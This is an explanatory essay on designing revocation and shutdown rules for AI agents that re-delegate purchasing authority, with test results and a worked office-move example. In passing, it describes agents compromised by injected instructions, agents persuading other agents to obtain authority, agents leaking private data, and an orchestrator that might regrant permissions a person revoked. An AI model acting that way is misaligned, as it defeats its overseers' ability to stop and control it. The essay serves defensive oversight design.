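Zhu and Wang tested a version of the protocol on 17 constructed cases. Seven of them involved a late action, which a separate worker process had scheduled before the controller tried to stop it.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Canceled the task and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Canceled the task, made the cut and installed the barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
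| Installed the barrier, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Installed the barrier while another process held an old copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

The other ten cases covered problems such as missing barriers, undelivered messages and work that needed two sources of authority. All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a separately written checker confirmed each one. Zhu and Wang also altered the records of these runs in 44 ways, for example to show a message as sent after the cut instead of before it. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have revealed the changes.

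The comparison in the table is small but informative. The worker had scheduled the action before the controller intervened, so the refusals came from the barrier rather than lucky timing. The altered records show that the checker examines the meaning of the events as well as the fingerprints.

Passing all 17 cases shows that the program follows its own rules in these situations. It is not a success rate, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and specified the correct outcomes rather than sampling real shutdowns. The tests ran locally, used harmless records in place of real actions, and contacted no outside service. They do not show that a commercial queue or payment service could install such a barrier, or how long a shutdown would take.

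The broader guarantee comes from a mathematical proof with demanding assumptions. The list of services must be complete, and every protected action must pass through a service that enforces the barrier. If the list omits one route to the payment service, the verdict could be positive while a payment is still on its way.

### Services that reveal nothing

Some services may offer no way to list their remaining work and no way to install a barrier. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can handle such a service perfectly. Their argument compares two possible situations:

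1. The service has no work left under P's authority.
2. The service holds one delayed task that can still use P's authority to make a purchase.

The two situations look identical from outside, so a verifier must treat them the same way. If it declares the shutdown complete, it is wrong in the second situation, and if it does not, it fails to certify a shutdown that is complete in the first. Choosing at random does not solve this, because the verifier would give each answer with the same probability in both situations.

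More computing power would not help, nor would a signed confirmation that the task had been canceled, since the service could send the same confirmation in both situations. The verifier should therefore answer "indeterminate".

Waiting helps only if the delayed task has a deadline. If the service reliably discards every unfinished task after 24 hours, the second situation cannot last longer than that. The operator would then need evidence that the service enforces the deadline and also applies it to any work the task has passed on.

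## Choosing revocation rules for authority that AI agents re-delegate

How far a revocation should reach depends on the reason for it. Cramer and Casini's contrast between a job change and an abuse of rights also applies to AI agents, but agents need additional rules for routine software replacements and for tasks that last only minutes.

Suppose Lena, a finance director, controls her company's purchasing account. She allows Maya, who is organizing an office move, and Omar, who runs the warehouse, to place orders and to authorize others to place them. Maya authorizes an orchestrator, which authorizes a furniture agent, a computer agent and a freight specialist that books deliveries. Omar also authorizes the freight specialist.

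```
                     Lena
                   /      \
                Maya       Omar
                 |           |
           orchestrator      |
          /      |     \     |
  furniture  computer   freight
    agent      agent   specialist
```

The table gives a rule for each of four reasons to revoke. These rules are inferences from the purpose of each revocation, except where the discussion below cites a proposal for them.

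| Reason | Propagation | Dominance | Resilience | Who may revoke | Who keeps authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new version replaces the orchestrator | Local | Weak | Non-resilient | Maya, or whoever manages upgrades for her | The new version and the other three agents |
| The furniture task ends | Global, within that task | Weak | Non-resilient | The system automatically, or Maya or the orchestrator earlier | Everyone except the furniture agent |
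| An attacker takes over the orchestrator | Global | Strong | Resilient | Lena or a security officer, while Maya can withdraw her own grant | The freight specialist, for Omar's work and after a check |
| Maya wants all work under her authority to stop | Global | Weak | Non-resilient | Maya, or Lena if Maya is unavailable | The freight specialist, for Omar's work only |

### Replacing the orchestrator

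Nobody distrusts the old orchestrator's choices, so a cascade would only interrupt the other agents' orders. The revocation should be local, as it should be when an employee is promoted, and the three grants need a new grantor. The new orchestrator is probably a better choice than Maya because it can more easily notice when an agent has finished its work. But it did not choose these agents, so the inherited grants should last only until the current orders are complete. The new orchestrator can then make new grants to the agents it still needs.

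Copying a grant to a new version of an agent can create extra authority. In an example from *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. If each receives a copy of the original grant, together they can spend 200 units. If Maya's orchestrator has spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget, its replacement should therefore receive only the remaining $40,000.

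The same paper requires the system to retire the old version and activate the new one in a single step, because a crash between two steps could leave both versions able to act. Going back to the old version requires a new authorization, even if the code is identical, and does not restore any money already spent. The prototype passed all 16 of its crash tests, though its designers chose the cases.

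It can also be unclear at the time of the change whether an order went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) considers a request that times out just before a revocation. The revocation prevents a second attempt, but the first may already have succeeded. The new orchestrator should treat the money for that order as spent until the supplier confirms what happened, or it might buy the same desks twice.

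### Ending one task

Once the furniture agent has ordered all the furniture, it should lose its authority, but the orchestrator and the freight specialist still need theirs for the computers. The system can make this distinction only if each grant names its task, much like System R's labelled grants. The software that issues grants should copy the task name automatically, so that no agent can omit it.

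*Delegation Rights* (2026) also recommends authorizing agents for specific tasks. It proposes that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work and, where applicable, trigger the deletion of data, without closing the user's account. Deletion matters because, after revocation, the furniture agent can't read new price lists but can still use the ones it has saved.

An end date makes delegated authority lapse even if nobody notices that the task is over. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a human owner gives an agent a credential that expires at a set time, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. The orchestrator should be able to end the furniture task early, since the worst result is a delay. Extending the end date should require Maya's approval, because otherwise the orchestrator could keep its helpers authorized indefinitely.

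### Containing a compromised orchestrator

Suppose an attacker tricks the orchestrator into ordering from a fake supplier. The orchestrator's decisions about other agents are suspect too, so the furniture and computer agents should lose their authority until Maya has checked them. A denial against the orchestrator is also needed to block new grants to it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator signals its subagents to stop when someone shuts it down. This works for a planned shutdown, but a compromised orchestrator may never send the signal. The report also recommends limiting how long agents can run and how many subagents can run at once. These limits do not depend on the orchestrator to stop its subagents.

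It is safer for the purchasing system to check the whole chain of delegations before it accepts an order. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a check that looks for a revocation at every step and never relies on an earlier result. The furniture agent's next order would then fail even if nobody had contacted that agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking an orchestrator also invalidates every credential derived from its authority. Omar's grant to the freight specialist does not derive from the orchestrator, so it would survive under either design.

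It is less clear whether the freight specialist should keep working. Liu and colleagues consider it appropriate to revoke an entire agent when someone has stolen its key, but here the attacker has compromised the orchestrator, not the specialist. However, the specialist has been receiving messages from the orchestrator, and *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, warns that such messages can carry malicious instructions from one agent to another. A sensible precaution is to pause the specialist, discard everything it received from the orchestrator, and restart it for Omar.

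Revoking the software's authority may not end the company's legal obligations. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorized can remain bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing about the revocation. A real supplier that had filled ten of the orchestrator's orders might have a claim if it accepted an eleventh an hour after the revocation. The company should notify its suppliers quickly, or arrange for them to check that every order is authorized.

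*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do such checks. The user signs a delegation token that refers to separate identity tokens for the user and the agent and specifies conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. The paper argues that this would reduce the need to rely on appearances, although it considers it uncertain how agency law will adapt to AI agents.

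### Stopping everything under one person's authority

If the company cancels the office move, Maya will want all orders for it stopped, even though all the agents have behaved well. Her revocation should remove authority from the orchestrator and from every agent with no other source of authority. The freight specialist can keep booking warehouse deliveries but must drop the office ones. Under the protocol in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, the office deliveries could continue only if the system moved them to Omar's authority, and Omar has no reason to approve deliveries to an office that nobody will use.

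The agents below Maya also lose the right to pass on her authority, so they cannot restore it to one another and no denial is needed. If Maya is unavailable, Lena can get the same result by revoking her own grant to Maya with a cascade. Closing orders that suppliers have already accepted will still take time.

This stops the work done under Maya's authority, but it does not switch off the freight specialist. To do that, Maya needs a power that her grant does not include.

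### When a second grantor keeps an agent running

Suppose Maya discovers that the freight specialist has been sending goods to the wrong addresses. She withdraws its authority, but Omar hasn't noticed the problem and leaves his grant in place. Under VERA's rule, an agent needs only one valid source of authority, so the specialist can keep placing orders. Preserving independently authorized agents protects Omar's legitimate work, but in this case it also leaves a faulty agent running.

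This objection is more serious for AI agents than for employees because an agent may be able to get a second grant just by asking another agent. Reid and colleagues explain that language models are generally not trained to question the authority behind an instruction, so an agent without permission can persuade one with permission to act on its behalf. If Omar had his own orchestrator, it might authorize the freight specialist without Omar considering whether to trust the specialist. The second grant would then be independent of Maya, but no other person would have judged whether to make it.

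There are four main ways to handle this:

| Rule | What happens if only Maya withdraws authority | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any one grantor is enough | The specialist keeps full authority through Omar | Maya cannot stop it |
| Every grantor must agree | The specialist loses all authority | Maya can stop Omar's work |
| Each grant has one source | Work for Maya stops, and work for Omar continues | A faulty agent can still harm Omar |
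| A designated person can override every grantor | Omar's work continues unless that person stops it | One person can make a costly mistake |

*SARC* seems to disagree with VERA about the default. It requires authority from all relevant principals unless the designer explicitly declares that any one of them is enough, and calls the opposite default unsafe. In its example, a purchase needs a request, a manager's approval and a budget release from finance. But this rule concerns the people whose approval an action needs, not everyone who has ever authorized the agent. A warehouse delivery does not need Maya's approval, so the two approaches can coexist if the system records which people are relevant to each kind of action.

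Requiring every grantor's continued agreement would be a poor rule for shared agents. An attacker with the right to delegate could disable the freight specialist by authorizing it and later withdrawing the authorization. Even honest grantors would cause frequent interruptions. If each grantor independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given month, an agent with two grantors loses all its authority in 19% of months under this rule, but in only 1% if one grantor is enough. With five grantors, the figures are 41% and 0.001%.

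Giving each grant one source is a better default. The freight specialist would have one grant for Maya's deliveries and another for Omar's, and each order would name the grant it uses. Maya could then end everything the specialist does for her without affecting Omar's deliveries. This adds administration, because the specialist cannot use Omar's grant to finish an order for Maya unless Omar approves it.

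Even when each team grants its authority separately, an agent can reveal one team's information while working for the other. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarizing meetings leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions. If the same running copy of the specialist serves both teams, Maya's prices could appear in a message to Omar's suppliers even after she has revoked its authority. Running a separate copy for each team would reduce this risk and let Maya's copy be shut down completely.

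None of this protects Omar from a faulty specialist, so someone should be able to stop the specialist for everyone. Lena is the natural choice because she controls the account. Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools or reverse planned actions, not just approve requests. An owner's denial that blocks the agent on every chain also avoids the slow access checks that conflicting denials from several people can cause.

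Lena's override should suspend authority instead of deleting it, so that one command can correct a mistake. Omar should be notified immediately so that he can object or book another carrier. The suspension should stay in force until someone reviews it, because if it expired automatically, a dangerous agent might restart over a weekend.

If Omar worked for a different company, perhaps nobody would have authority over both teams. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that serve independent people or organizations, treats this as a defining problem. No single person can settle a disagreement between two such agents. Lena could still refuse the specialist's orders on her own account, but she could not stop it from working elsewhere. This limit seems reasonable, since she isn't responsible for other companies' purchases.

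*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people other than their user, lists conflicts between principals as a subject for future work. Until there is a better answer, *SARC*'s approach seems sensible. It requires either precedence rules set in advance or escalation, and does not let agents settle a conflict by negotiating in ordinary language, because nobody could audit the result.

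### Denials, reissued grants and responsibility

Agents should be able to withdraw grants they have made, but not to issue denials that block other people's grants. In the 1997 database model, a single user with the grant option could lock out everyone except the owner. A compromised agent could do the same within seconds. But software may also detect an attack long before a person does, so a company could let a separate monitoring system suspend an agent and alert Lena at once, but require a person to make the denial permanent.

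An agent should also need fresh approval before it reissues authority that a person has revoked. Otherwise, if Maya withdrew the furniture agent's permission, the orchestrator might treat the missing permission as an obstacle and grant it again. The system should record Maya's decision and refuse the new grant until she approves it.

Proposals differ on who should approve an agent's delegations in the first place:

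- *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, requires a person to sign the certificate and policy of every subagent. A parent agent cannot approve a subagent's request.
- South and colleagues describe an agent that receives work and replies with a precise statement of its permissions. Either the user or the agent that sent the work can approve it.
- *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that an agent may need to consult an external verifier if it cannot judge whether another agent is trustworthy.

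AESP's rule gives Maya the most control, but she would have to sign 50 times if the freight specialist needed 50 helpers. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive repeated approval requests pay less attention and eventually approve by reflex. They recommend automated policies for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for serious ones. Maya could approve a category of helpers in advance, such as agents that may read delivery schedules but not place orders, and review only requests outside that category.

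When a new orchestrator takes over grants, the record should show both the original grantor and the current one, for the same reason that Bertino and colleagues suggested logging reissued grants. Reid and colleagues also recommend linking every agent to a named person who is accountable for its operation. In this example, that person could be Maya, who can explain and correct the decision even if she did not choose the specialist herself.

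### Limits on depth and on grantors

Limiting delegation depth makes chains easier to check and revoke. AESP sets a configurable maximum of five. *AGENTCAP* sets a maximum for each delegation rule, so a freight specialist could be allowed to use helpers while a furniture agent was not. *Overlaying Governance* makes a depth limit optional.

However, useful work may need more delegation steps than the limit allows. If Maya allowed only two steps, from her to the orchestrator and from the orchestrator to the freight specialist, the specialist could not authorize a customs agent. The orchestrator would have to do so, although it probably knows less about customs. The orchestrator might instead give the specialist broader permissions to do the customs work itself, which would defeat the purpose of the limit.

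A depth limit also does little to control the number of agents. If every agent authorizes ten others, the five levels below the orchestrator can contain 111,110 agents. A cap on the total limits the number directly, though it may stop a large job that legitimately needs more.

*LCM* (2026), a system for managing the information that AI agents keep available, sets no fixed limit on delegation depth. Instead, a subagent that creates another must state which work it is handing over and which it will keep. This rule is meant to prevent an endless chain in which each agent passes its entire task to the next, and no runaway delegation was observed in the system's evaluation. However, the rule permits a long chain in which each agent keeps a small piece of work, so it does not replace a depth limit designed to make revocation manageable.

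*Bounded Agents* (2026) combines a depth limit with five other limits, including ones on cost and irreversible effects. The system sets these limits at the start of a session. Agents cannot raise them, and they can only become stricter further down the chain. For revocation, the limit on irreversible effects may matter most. A long chain of agents that only compare prices can do less lasting damage than one agent that sends a large payment just before Maya revokes its authority.

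Limiting the number of grantors means fewer people might need to act to stop an agent, and it keeps the grant record smaller. With only one grantor, though, the freight specialist would have to stop working for Omar whenever Maya revoked her grant, unless each team ran its own copy. A limit of two would allow one backup grantor but could exclude a third team.

Such a limit should account for where the grantors got their own authority. If the orchestrator and the computer agent both authorized the freight specialist, the specialist would have two grantors, but both of their grants would disappear when Maya revoked her grant, while Omar's grant would survive.

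### Agreement among the proposals and missing evidence

The recent proposals largely agree that an agent should pass on no more authority than it has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* would further limit this to what the subtask requires. Several proposals also start the chain of delegation with a person. The proposals differ more over what should happen when an agent has several sources of authority. According to Liu and colleagues, South and colleagues' framework authenticates delegations but does not define exactly which agents lose authority when someone withdraws a delegation. VERA defines this, but only for cases where any one source of authority is enough.

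There is little evidence about which rules work best in practice. The tests of VERA and of the shutdown and replacement protocols did not use production systems, so they cannot show how often a second grantor protects useful work or how often it keeps a faulty agent running.

Companies that use agents could collect much of this evidence themselves. They could record the reason for each revocation, which agents lost authority, and how many of those agents regained it within a week. Many quick reauthorizations after routine revocations would suggest that the rule removes too much authority. To detect whether it removes too little, companies would also need to look for actions agents took using authority that should already have ended.
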